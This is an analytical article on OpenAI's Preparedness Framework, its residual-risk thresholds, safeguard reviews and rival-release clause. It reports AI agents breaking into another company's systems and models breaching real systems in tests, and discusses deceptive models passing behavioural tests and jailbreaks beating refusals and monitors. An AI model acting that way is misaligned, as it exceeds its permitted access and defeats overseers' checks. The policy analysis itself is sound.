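# OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its relative, residual-risk approach to AI risk thresholds

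## What the Preparedness Framework is and how its limits changed between 2023 and 2025

The Preparedness Framework is the policy in which OpenAI sets conditions for developing and releasing AI models that could contribute to very large harms. OpenAI published a beta version on 18 December 2023 and version 2 on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's own staff test the models, an internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises on whether the protections are good enough, and the company's leadership decides. Other developers have similar policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

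OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows that the company was still assessing models against version 2's categories and thresholds in November 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest danger level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers only extreme outcomes. Version 2 (2025) defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The beta used the same dollar figure for "catastrophic risk" but described the human toll only as severe harm or death for "many individuals". OpenAI concedes that this is a high bar and leaves lesser harms to the rest of its safety work. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), a separate document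 on the company's duties under Californian and European law, sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability when the risk from it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible causal path to harm and be measurable, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with older tools and no frontier AI. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet all five criteria, and each has two capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route, one "with no ready precedent".

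| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole making of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal alone |
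| AI self-improvement | Has an impact equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

The first model to reach Critical in any area, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, was Astra in September 2026, for its cyber capabilities.

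### The beta: a ceiling on the risk left after mitigation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each had four risk levels, "low", "medium", "high" and "critical". Although these were called risk levels, their definitions mostly described what a model could do. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model was rated medium if it made attackers markedly more productive at key tasks (OpenAI's example was working more than twice as fast). It was rated critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help.

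OpenAI planned to score each model twice. For the pre-mitigation score, testers would evaluate the most dangerous version they could produce, without protections, including copies fine-tuned for a particular misuse. For the post-mitigation score, they would run the same evaluations on the model with its protections on. In an illustrative scorecard in the beta, an imaginary model completes some share of freelance jobs on Fiverr before mitigation, with a little assistance. After mitigation, its success rate is 0%, and its autonomy rating drops from medium to low.

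OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below in every area, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. If a model's pre-mitigation score reached high, OpenAI promised to strengthen its defences against theft, because a thief who had the model could get round the protections.

An example at the end of the beta illustrates the deployment rule. The evaluation team reports that a newly trained model has reached "high" in persuasion before mitigation, which the beta defines as producing content about as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". The chair of the SAG accepts the evidence. OpenAI then cannot deploy the model until mitigations lower the score to "medium", the persuasiveness of an ordinary op-ed. It must also secure the model against likely thieves, in this case foreign disinformation groups. Staff propose a set of mitigations,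 the leadership approves it, and the board does not overrule the decision. For the rest of development, the model keeps testing at "high" without the mitigations and "medium" with them. Outside auditors confirm the result, if OpenAI can find qualified ones, and OpenAI deploys the model.

The safeguards in this example leave the underlying model as persuasive as it was before. So the beta already limited residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and never barred a model for its raw ability alone. But the limit was a named level on a scale, which OpenAI had defined in writing before the model existed. An outsider who disagreed with a release could at least argue that the safeguarded model was above medium.

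The ceiling never blocked a deployment, so it is hard to judge how well it would have held. In the system card for o3-mini, a reasoning model released in January 2025, OpenAI rated the model medium risk overall before mitigation, which was low enough to deploy it without any protections. OpenAI rewrote the rule in version 2 three months later, shortly before it expected the limit to matter. At the time, it wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity.

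### Version 2: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk

In version 2, OpenAI separated capability from risk. High and Critical now describe what a model can do, and safeguards do not lower the rating. A model rated High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model rated Critical must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

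High biological capability requires security controls, and protection against misuse before external release. High cyber capability also requires protection against misalignment (the model causing harm on its own) when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. For High self-improvement, the requirements table lists only security controls. At Critical, in all three areas, version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As worded, the "sufficiently minimize" test applies after that. Under the beta, by contrast, development could resume only once the model's score was back below a set limit.

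The 2025 update changed the test that safeguards had to pass, which was a smaller change than press coverage suggested. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models after taking appropriate steps, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". But the old limit applied to risk after mitigation, so the beta also allowed OpenAI to release a model that was high risk before mitigation, as the persuasion example shows.

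OpenAI explains the change in the change log to version 2, where it calls re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and promises a more thorough assessment of each safeguard. It does not spell out the flaw there, but an example shows it. On a second run of the biology test, a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens would refuse them and score close to zero. That score covers only the questions as the testers worded them, so it is poor evidence about a user who spends a week hunting for a wording that gets past the refusals.

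The method can also miss real reductions in risk. Suppose OpenAI protects the same model by checking customers' identities, watching for suspicious use and banning accounts. These measures might well stop an attack, but they would not change the model's answers on the test or its score. The beta listed restricting release to trusted parties as a potentially effective mitigation, but repeating the capability test could not have measured its effect. OpenAI had promised to look for the worst known case in the post-mitigation tests too, which helps account for clever wording but not for protections outside the model. In the change log, OpenAI wrote that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability".

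Under version 2, OpenAI lists the plausible ways a given deployment could lead to severe harm, picks safeguards for each, and sets a measure and a pass mark for every safeguard. This is a better way to find out whether the protections work, but OpenAI sets the pass marks separately for each deployment, and version 2 contains no level or figure for the overall risk that may remain. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, promises "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimizing a risk means in practice. The framework itself contains examples of safeguards and tests, which OpenAI warns against reading as a definitive checklist.

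OpenAI also deleted "low" and "medium" from the scale, saying they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This is an odd reason, since "medium" had been the ceiling for deployment. Read charitably, it means that no duty ever began at low or medium, so "medium or below" was just a long way of writing "not high". Even so, the natural replacement would have been a rule that risk after safeguards must stay below a stated level, measured by better means than repeating the capability test. OpenAI instead dropped both the faulty measurement and the limit.

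The Critical threshold for cybersecurity became easier to reach in version 2, because a model now needs to break "many hardened real-world critical systems" rather than all software, as in the beta. The Critical threshold for biology became harder to reach in one respect, because it no longer includes a model that enables *anyone* to create a known threat.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in version 2. It argued that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion and moved them to other policies, including its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. The model in the beta's worked example would therefore cross no threshold in version 2. OpenAI did list "harmful manipulation" in its 2026 legal-compliance document, which describes the company's approach to the subject as exploratory.

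### Three senses in which a limit can be relative

People who call OpenAI's limits relative may mean that the limits apply to the risk that remains after safeguards, to risk compared with a fixed point in the past, or to risk compared with what rivals have released. A policy can have one of these properties without the others.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 novices try to make a known pathogen. With the tools available in 2021, 2 would succeed. With a new OpenAI model, 30 would succeed if its safeguards were removed and 4 if they were on. A rival has released a model with no safeguards, and 28 would succeed with that.

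A limit on residual risk applies to the 4, the figure after safeguards. An absolute limit on capability applies to the 30, the figure before safeguards, and forbids release however good the protections are. The absolute limit does not depend on anyone's estimate of how well a filter works, but it also rules out giving the model to a vetted laboratory that would use it for vaccines. Both versions of the framework are relative, meaning they limit the risk that remains after safeguards. A relative limit can still be firm, as in "No more than 5 in 100 after safeguards, whatever anybody else does." The beta's "medium" was a rough attempt to express that kind of limit in words.

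A limit set against a fixed past baseline measures the difference between 30 and 2. Version 2 uses this kind of limit to define High biological capability, which requires that a model give novices meaningful help relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. An absolute threshold would count all 30, even if most of those people could have managed without the model. In practice, the two approaches give similar results as long as the baseline date doesn't change. The 2021 figure remains 2 however many capable chatbots reach the market, so a new model isn't treated as less risky because it resembles existing products. OpenAI still used the 2021 date in its compliance document five years later.

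The beta lacked this protection. It defined low risk in this area as usefulness comparable to "existing resources", such as textbooks and search engines, but gave no year, so the baseline could have risen as search engines added AI. Version 2 is inconsistent, since its self-improvement thresholds refer to 2024 but its High cyber threshold still refers to removing "existing bottlenecks" without giving a date. The Critical thresholds in biology and cybersecurity have no baseline and depend only on whether a model can do the things described.

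A limit set relative to what rivals have released depends on the difference between 30 and 28. By that measure, the new model adds almost nothing, even with every safeguard switched off. This reasoning has some basis, since an attacker whom OpenAI turns away can go to the other company. But it makes the result depend on a competitor's conduct, and the worse that conduct is, the less OpenAI's own model appears to add. An absolute limit would not change after the rival's release. In version 2, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguard requirements after such a release, under certain conditions. The beta's limits on deployment and development had no such exception, so OpenAI could not release a model that scored "high" after mitigation, even if a competitor was already selling an equivalent one.

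## How OpenAI judges the risk left after safeguards

Unless OpenAI invokes that clause, the release of a High model depends only on the judgement of whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Version 2 specifies who gathers the evidence and who makes this judgement.

### From capability tests to a decision

OpenAI assesses any new or changed deployment that could plausibly cross a capability threshold and whose risks no earlier safeguards review covers. This includes every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent that only its own staff will use, if the agent is a substantial advance. Staff first run automated tests. For each test, OpenAI decides beforehand what score would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get it to do. OpenAI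 treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because techniques for drawing out those abilities keep improving.

The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG considers both the scores and how sound the tests were. It can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff choose safeguards for each route to severe harm. If a terrorist might seek the model's help with a pathogen, for example, OpenAI could argue that the model will refuse and that its refusals withstand jailbreaks (prompts written to get round them), that monitoring would catch the terrorist in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. One of these arguments may be enough. Staff might measure the strength of the refusals by the effort expert testers need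 to find a jailbreak. If the danger is that the model itself causes harm, OpenAI could argue that the model cannot carry out long tasks alone, or that it has no channel through which to do damage.

All this goes into a Safeguards Report, along with known gaps in the evidence and an assessment of the residual risk. The SAG can then express confidence that the safeguards are sufficient and recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that they work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger safeguards or different conditions of release. In deciding, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose.

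OpenAI's leadership then decides, and its powers include "accepting any residual risks". Version 2 defines leadership as the CEO or a person the CEO designates. Leadership can reject the SAG's advice or decide without the SAG's participation. It also appoints the SAG's chair and members, who serve one-year terms.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. But version 2 doesn't require OpenAI to wait for the board before releasing a model, so a reversal could come when the model is already in use. Employees may ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendations, so they might find out if leadership overrode the SAG.

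Version 2 also says that a High model "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment, but it lets leadership reject the SAG's findings. It does not explain what happens if the SAG finds the safeguards insufficient and the CEO disagrees. In practice, the CEO decides whether they are sufficient, unless the board steps in.

### A worked example of residual risk

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous help from a model. The model refuses 95% of them, so 50 get through. Monitoring catches 80% of those before they do harm, which leaves 10 successful attempts, or 1% of the original 1,000.

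The 80% figure is the weak point in this calculation. Testers may have measured it on ordinary harmful requests, but the 50 attempts that get past the refusals probably come from the most skilled attackers. If the disguise that gets a request past the model also gets it past the monitor, all 50 succeed, and the residual risk is five times as high even though neither safeguard's test score has changed. Testers have to attack both safeguards at once to find out whether the true number is closer to 10 or 50.

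Even a reliable count wouldn't settle the hardest part of the judgement, which is how much harm the leaked answers could do. Ten leaked answers about a well-known software flaw matter far less than ten that give working instructions for a pathogen. The 1,000 isn't fixed either, because attackers who fail can try again.

Version 2 sets no figure for the risk that may remain, so it doesn't settle whether 10 or 50 would be too many. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, came closer to a figure when he discussed biological misuse in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). He said that neither 99% nor "one in 100,000" would be good enough and that OpenAI needed "near perfection". If he meant a failure rate of one in 100,000, the 1% in the example is at least a thousand times too high. OpenAI has not written that standard into the framework.

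### How firmly the wording binds OpenAI

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, complained mainly in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that version 2's sections on safeguards don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. He thought a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk could be made about any dangerous model, so readers learn almost nothing from it. He did find version 2 better organised than the beta, and he welcomed its attention to models that might cause harm on their own.

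Stein-Perlman's strongest criticism concerns misalignment. OpenAI might accept evidence that a model behaved well in tests, or that earlier models caused no trouble in use. A model that was trying to deceive its developers could pass such tests by misbehaving only rarely, and then do serious damage after deployment. He concluded that tests of behaviour cannot provide strong evidence against such deception. He also expected OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wanted, with or without the SAG's agreement.

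Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a more formal method in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They analysed the framework's provisions using a scale from research on how objects shape what people can do with them. The scale runs from "allow" through "encourage" and "request" to "demand". In their reading, the framework "requests" some evaluations and safeguards but "demands" none. They found that it "refuses" only attempts by the SAG to block a decision by leadership.

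Two of their arguments are weak. They argue that the framework cannot require anything because it is "nothing more than a PDF file", but that is true of every written policy, however strict. They also read the deletion of the word "medium" as encouragement to deploy models at that level, but the beta already allowed it. Their point about decision rights is much stronger, because the framework plainly lets one person accept any residual risk and so cannot guarantee a particular safeguard.

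### The case for judgement and the case for numbers

Other dangerous industries have numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Many industries also set a middle band, in which operators must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

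For AI, a company might promise that a model will not raise the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. Among the advantages Koessler and colleagues see are that a company could compare cyber and biological risks in the same units and spend its safety budget accordingly, and that it would have to choose the limit before it knew how risky its next model was. The second advantage is relevant to OpenAI because it decides what "sufficiently" means when a finished model is waiting for release.

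Nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well. There are few past incidents, the worst outcomes are rare, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know about their models' abilities, and governments, which know about likely attackers. A firm limit would also tempt a company to lower its estimate instead of the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore do not want numerical limits alone to decide releases. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, much as OpenAI does, but use a stated limit on risk to help decide where to set those thresholds. A breach of the limit could also trigger a notice to the board or a regulator.

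Others have tried to define common limits. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, makes recommendations to governments as well as companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) develops shared risk thresholds for cyber, biology and automated AI research, arguing that companies have set their own ad hoc and with little justification. OpenAI's vagueness is not unusual. At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by late 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), but the field still lacked clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of defining acceptable risk.

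Uncertainty is a good argument against a limit expressed in expected deaths, but a much weaker one against limits on safeguard performance. OpenAI can measure how long experts take to break a model's protections and how many harmful requests its monitors miss, and version 2 already tells staff to set a pass mark for each safeguard. If OpenAI published those marks before testing, outsiders could check whether a model had met them without anyone having to guess the probability of a catastrophe.

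### The first High ratings

OpenAI first applied the High standard on 17 July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks through a web browser and a command line. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI now based its case for releasing a model on its safeguards instead of on the limits of the model's abilities. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating as the kind of caution other developers should copy. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary rating that August.

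Cybersecurity followed on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that it was the first model to reach the indicative scores on all three of the company's cyber tests. These were professional hacking puzzles, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and full operations against simulated networks. The model completed 80% of the network scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular, an outside security company, tested it on. OpenAI could not rule out High capability and again chose the more cautious rating.

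The safeguards consisted of refusals, a monitor that read prompts and answers, penalties for suspicious accounts, and identity checks for people who often used the riskier functions. OpenAI published unusually detailed results for the monitor:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Catching harmful or high-risk content in a deliberately hard set of examples | Caught 77.8% of user prompts and 88.8% of model responses |
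| Share of the monitor's alarms on those examples that were correct | 37.1% for prompts, 24.1% for responses |
| Search for "universal" jailbreaks that work on all six test requests (1,375 hours) | 6 complete jailbreaks and 14 partial ones |
| Search for harmful content that the monitor missed (2,151 hours) | 132 confirmed misses |

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a version of the model with the monitor switched on. Its staff took about ten hours to write a jailbreak that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests within 200 tries at each. This is close to the bad case in the worked example, where the same attackers beat both refusals and monitoring. OpenAI also noticed that more skilled groups of testers found universal jailbreaks faster, so an average over all testers would understate what the best attackers can do.

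The SAG nevertheless found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI said that jailbreaks were hard to find, that users who found one would still face detection and account penalties, and that it could quickly fix any that became public. The 200 tries partly support this, since an attacker who needs many attempts gives the company many chances to notice. But OpenAI also said detection could fail if banned users returned under new identities, false alarms buried the real ones, or an attacker split a campaign into requests that each looked harmless. The published explanation shows that the safeguards helped, but it includes no estimate of how much risk these gaps leave and no score at which the SAG would have opposed the release.

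### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The cyber rating also raised the question of whether OpenAI needed safeguards against misalignment. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that version 2's table of requirements lists for large-scale internal use. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the group argued this broke both OpenAI's own policy and the California law, SB 53. That law took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

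OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In a note in the system card published with the model, it had called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It wrote that it had meant the safeguards to be necessary only when High cyber capability occurs together with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, citing substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the SAG.

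Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the text did not seem ambiguous to him. The requirements column indeed does not make the safeguards conditional on long-range autonomy. But the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, mentions it, and Stein-Perlman had already written in his review of version 2 that it was unclear whether the safeguards depended on it. Because he was a critic of OpenAI's policy, his reading is good evidence that the ambiguity was real. OpenAI resolved the ambiguity in its own favour on the day of the release, which is harder to excuse.

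The facts about autonomy are also less reassuring than OpenAI's answer suggests. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. It also conceded that its internal monitoring, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. So if the Midas Project's reading was right, that monitoring could not have met the requirement. OpenAI applied the cyber safeguards because it could not rule out High cyber capability, yet it treated the lack of evidence about autonomy as a reason to leave out the extra safeguards.

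The California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly put these misalignment safeguards in place.

### Acceptable levels under the law

When OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework, written to meet SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, has a clearer rule for residual risk. If that risk exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. But the framework gives no figure for an acceptable level, and the further safeguards must "sufficiently minimize risk", which repeats the wording of version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.

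OpenAI also promises "appropriate safety margins". Its one example is treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold when tests cannot rule this out, as it did with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. That margin makes safeguards apply sooner, but it does not strengthen them or reduce how much risk may remain once they are in place.

More usefully, OpenAI must also document, for each model, why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. If it has grounds to think the reasoning has failed for a model the EU rules cover, it must reassess the risk and update its report on the model as appropriate. OpenAI also reviews the framework at least once a year, publishes material changes to it with reasons within 30 days, and draws up a plan to correct any breach of the European code.

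SB 53 leaves the content of the safety plan largely to the company. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law to Nolan as a very low floor, under which a company must adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it, and not violate it. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties that could run into millions of dollars. Since May, OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as the plan the law requires. That document does not repeat the table entry at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, so a similar complaint would now seem to have a weaker basis.

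Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily.

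## The clause that allows weaker safeguards after a rival's release

Section 4.3 of version 2 ("Marginal risk") makes OpenAI's safeguard requirements depend partly on how other companies behave. OpenAI reasons that if a rival releases a dangerous model without good safeguards, the risk of severe harm may rise a great deal whatever OpenAI does, and OpenAI's own safeguards can then do less to reduce it. In that case OpenAI may "adjust" the safeguards it requires. The conditions attached to this make sense only for a reduction, though the word "adjust" could also cover an increase.

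### What OpenAI has to establish

| Condition | What Section 4.3 leaves open |
|---|---|
| A rival has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's | What makes two sets of safeguards comparable |
| OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this | What evidence is enough, and whether anyone outside OpenAI checks it |
| Weaker safeguards would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm | How large an increase is meaningful |
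| OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment | Whether it must do so before the change, name the rival or describe the safeguards it is giving up |
| OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to validate this | How to rank different kinds of safeguards, and who receives the information |

OpenAI itself judges whether it has met each condition, and no regulator or auditor has to agree.

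The adjustment applies only to the capability area in question, so a rival's unprotected hacking model would not justify weaker protections against biological misuse. But Section 4.3 sets no end date for the adjustment. If the rival later withdrew its model or fixed its safeguards, the clause would not oblige OpenAI to restore the old requirements.

In the 2025 announcement, OpenAI described the trigger as a rival releasing a system, but Section 4.3 also covers a rival that has only developed one. Outsiders can test a released model, whereas OpenAI would usually have to judge an unreleased one from leaks or the rival's own statements. That evidence would rarely be enough to satisfy any strict reading of "rigorously confirm".

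OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival requires less of OpenAI when the rival's safeguards are weaker. If the rival has none, a single crude filter would be enough to keep the promise. The promise is also hard to check when the two companies protect their models differently. One might have refusals that are hard to break while the other verifies every customer's identity, and each could sincerely claim to be more careful.

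Under the clause, a rival's release can only change how strong OpenAI's safeguards have to be. Version 2 already allows OpenAI to release a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, even if no rival has released one. Press coverage made the clause sound broader than it is. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

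### Rivals' models also count under Section 4.2

OpenAI can take rivals into account without using the clause. Under Section 4.2, the SAG considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, along with the model's capability, the threat and the strength of the safeguards. To assess this baseline, OpenAI reviews other companies' deployed models that have crossed a threshold, and any public evidence of how those companies safeguard them.

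None of the conditions in Section 4.3 applies to this clause. The rival need not have been careless, and OpenAI doesn't have to confirm anything "rigorously", keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, or announce that a competitor's model affected the outcome. Elsewhere in version 2, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which might reveal the competitor's influence, but it may summarize or redact what it publishes.

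The two sections can be read as separating the SAG's use of the baseline to decide whether safeguards reach the required level (Section 4.2) from OpenAI's changes to the level itself (Section 4.3). That distinction would be clear if the required level were a number. But the only standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the SAG could find weaker safeguards sufficient because similar models were already on sale. The practical result would be the same as a formal adjustment under Section 4.3.

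OpenAI doesn't say whether the baseline should count for or against releasing a model. It could be a reason for more caution, for instance if attackers could combine two companies' models to do what neither can do alone. But the change log links OpenAI's "focus on marginal risk" to the other systems on the market, which suggests that danger from those systems is more likely to count in favour of release.

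### How a rival's release changes the arithmetic

Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 2% chance each year of an attack that causes severe harm, and OpenAI's model would add 0.1 percentage points with strict safeguards or 0.5 with weaker ones. These figures are invented, and adding them ignores the small chance of two attacks in the same year.

| Situation | Total risk with OpenAI's strict safeguards | Total risk with its weaker safeguards | Effect of loosening |
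|---|---|---|---|
| No rival model | 0.1% | 0.5% | Up 0.4 points, to five times the old figure |
| Rival model available, and OpenAI's extra attackers would not have used it | 2.1% | 2.5% | Up 0.4 points, or about a fifth |
| Rival model available, and all of OpenAI's extra attackers would have used it | 2.1% | 2.1% | Close to zero |

In each of the first two rows, OpenAI's decision adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of an attack. If an attack would kill 5,000 people, that means 20 more expected deaths a year, with or without the rival. The increase is smaller in the second row only as a proportion of the total, which was already large. Version 2 doesn't specify whether OpenAI would judge a "meaningful" increase in percentage points or as a proportion of the total. If it used proportions, the same increase would pass the test more easily when the existing risk was higher.

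The third row gives the main argument for the clause. If everyone OpenAI turns away gets the same help elsewhere, turning them away prevents nothing. But a rival's release doesn't show that this is the case. Attackers may not switch if the other model is less capable, costs more or needs expensive hardware, and some may want OpenAI's model for the steps the rival's model fails at. If half of those turned away would have switched, loosening the safeguards adds 0.2 points, still twice as much as OpenAI's model added under strict safeguards.

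The argument is strongest when the rival has released an equally capable open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Nobody can recall such a model or control who uses it. The argument is weaker when the rival offers its model as a paid service, because the rival might still add safeguards or ban the attacker.

For misalignment, the argument hardly works. If OpenAI's model escapes its controls and causes damage, that damage was no less likely because another company also had a badly controlled model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios. Neither company's lapse replaced the other's. Yet Section 4.3 doesn't distinguish between safeguards against misuse and safeguards against misalignment, so OpenAI could in principle weaken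 both.

### When several companies adjust in turn

Now suppose that five careful companies each add 0.1% and one reckless company adds 2%, for a total of 2.5%. Each careful company has a clause like OpenAI's. They weaken their safeguards one after another, and each then adds 0.5% instead of 0.1%. As in the second row above, the extra attackers would not have used another model.

| Company | Total risk before it moves | Total risk after | Rise, as a share of the total before |
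|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5% | 2.9% | 16% |
| Second | 2.9% | 3.3% | 14% |
| Third | 3.3% | 3.7% | 12% |
| Fourth | 3.7% | 4.1% | 11% |
| Fifth | 4.1% | 4.5% | 10% |

The total has risen by 80%, although no single company raised it by more than 16%. Each later step looked more harmless than the one before, because the earlier steps had become part of the baseline. Together the five careful companies now add 2.5%, which is more than the reckless one adds. Each of them is still more protective than the reckless company, so the condition that OpenAI included "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety" would not have stopped any of them.

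That condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to a rival's level, but the least careful company's safeguards still set the minimum. A fixed baseline, like the 2021 date in the High threshold for biology, would work better. If every company had to compare the new total with the original 2.5%, the fifth would have to justify an 80% rise instead of a 10% one.

### Reactions in April 2025

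Some critics treated the clause as proof that OpenAI's promises were not firm. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone", and that the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom. He thought competitive pressure, rather than safety, governed the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, said in the same article that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He was referring to companies racing to build AI that could replace people, and did not discuss the terms of the clause.

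Marcus was right that the clause makes the policy less predictable. A government that reads version 2 can't tell which safeguards a future High model will have, because that depends partly on the worst behaviour among OpenAI's competitors. But the criticised statement, that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements, came from the short announcement, where the next sentence listed most of the conditions for doing so. A company that only wanted to match its rivals would have had little reason to promise to admit the change publicly first.

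Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that version 2 could really constrain OpenAI, but in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* he called its section on marginal risk good. He did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, but he thought that promising to say so publicly and to share evidence was better than promising nothing. He also suggested that if OpenAI's safeguards were ever inadequate, the section could make it easier for the company to admit it.

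This last point is the best defence of the clause. A company under commercial pressure may weaken its safeguards whatever its policy says, and without an exception it would be tempted to call the weaker safeguards sufficient and not disclose the change. The clause lets it weaken them openly. However, Section 4.2 also lets the SAG count rivals' models in OpenAI's favour without any announcement. The commitment to openness would be stronger if OpenAI had to use Section 4.3 whenever a competitor's release led it to accept weaker protections.

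Strict filters that stop attackers also stop some security staff and vaccine researchers, which critics of the clause tend to overlook. When the same dangerous help is freely available elsewhere, blocking those users makes nobody much safer. The clause may also discourage recklessness a little, because a company that attracts customers by dropping its safeguards can't expect to keep that advantage if its competitors may loosen theirs.

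Still, this treats the rival's conduct as something OpenAI can only respond to. A rule binding every developer would address the problem earlier by stopping the unprotected release. OpenAI has since argued for something similar. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals that followed the Hugging Face incident, calls for collective action among the leading laboratories, along with government measures that change their incentives.

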